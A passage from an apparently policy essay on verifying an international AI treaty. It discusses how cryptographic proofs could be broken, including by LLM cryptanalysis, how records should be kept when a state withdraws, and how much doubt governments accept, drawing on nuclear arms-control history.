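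A broader test suggests that newer designs are at greater risk. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a benchmark of 191 tasks, drawn mainly from NIST competitions. Five leading models broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes with known practical attacks, as well as between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack.

A treaty should therefore choose old, heavily studied methods and renew its proofs on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, without waiting for a warning that may not come. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, before publishing it, but a government that found a way to forge its rival's signatures might tell nobody.

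Full copies of the ledger are the best defence against a secret codebreaking breakthrough. Even if A could forge every hash and signature, it could not change the text stored on computers in B and three neutral countries. The records of A's traffic would be more vulnerable, because B holds only their hashes and A could substitute false records that match. The taps should therefore use two joined hash functions from the start.

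### When a state leaves

The treaty may also end while its cryptography is still secure. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) describes the treaty as a "hollow shell" from then until it expired in February 2026. While they are still cooperating, the parties to an AI treaty should agree on what will happen to its records after it ends. The following rules are an illustration.

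If A withdraws, all five holders, including A, should keep their copies of the ledger. On A's last day, they sign a final root and print it in newspapers so that nobody can later add to the shared history. A receives no new entries after that.

The custody rules also need an exit clause. Under the arrangement suggested earlier, both rivals must agree to any rule change, so if A left, the rules could never be changed. A's vote should lapse when it leaves, and a substitute chosen in advance should take over its key and its place among the holders.

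Sealed evidence stored abroad is harder to divide. A could withdraw to escape an inquiry if it were allowed to take its files home, but no state would agree to store evidence abroad if leaving gave the other side access to all of it. A reasonable compromise would be for the custodians to keep files connected to an open inquiry in the vault, where B and two neutrals could still open them, and return the rest to A.

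Nobody could force A to keep the traffic stored in its own buildings if it withdrew. The treaty should therefore require six months' notice of withdrawal and let B continue its audits during that time, with a larger final sample. B would still have the hashes afterwards, so if A returned years later and had kept its traffic, inspectors could resume checking the old records.

### How much doubt a government will accept

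Daley argues that better instruments do not determine how much verification is enough. He describes the 1963 argument over numbers of inspections, and also a dispute about whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the device in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult such a test would be to carry out and hide.

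In his view, AI could make such disputes self-reinforcing. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which increases its rival's doubts. Politicians in the rival state use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis software may speed up the cycle, because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from nuclear history. Technology limited what states could verify, but the main obstacles were political, at home and abroad. Panda and McKeon advise governments not to plan around the worst case, but acknowledge that this gets harder as the stakes rise.

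The American analysts Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. Clean audits would ease some suspicions of this kind but not others. Suppose B's government is 90 percent sure that A is falsifying one record in a thousand. One clean audit should reduce that to about 31 percent, and a second to about 2 percent. Now suppose B sees a 45 percent chance that A is falsifying records and a 45 percent chance that A is instead using a hidden data centre. However many audits A passes, B should remain about 82 percent sure that A is cheating, because the audits would not detect a hidden site.

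One reply is that cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs can break Daley's cycle. Lawfare argues that these methods would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. Daley accepts that they can limit what a particular check reveals, but does not think anyone has shown that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state.

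Verification can be useful even if some doubt remains. *If you can't trust then verify* cites the American and Soviet inspectors who watched each other's missile factories. These inspections let the two governments keep the treaty without trusting each other. An AI treaty likewise needs only to make serious cheating risky enough that both states prefer to comply.

Daley's proposals would make that easier. He wants experts from both sides to test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed, publish what remains uncertain, and base any demand for more access on tested evidence. An international group of scientists did similar work for two decades before its ideas became part of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short cycles of this work that could begin unofficially.

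This reply assumes that both governments want an agreement, and Daley is clear that verification cannot make them want one. If they do, they can settle many arguments before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. Suppose A and B have both signed a rule that 12 unexplained mismatches in 30,000 trigger a hardware examination. A minister in B who wants to denounce A over a single mismatch, or a minister in A who wants to dismiss 15, would have to explain why their own government agreed to a threshold of 12.
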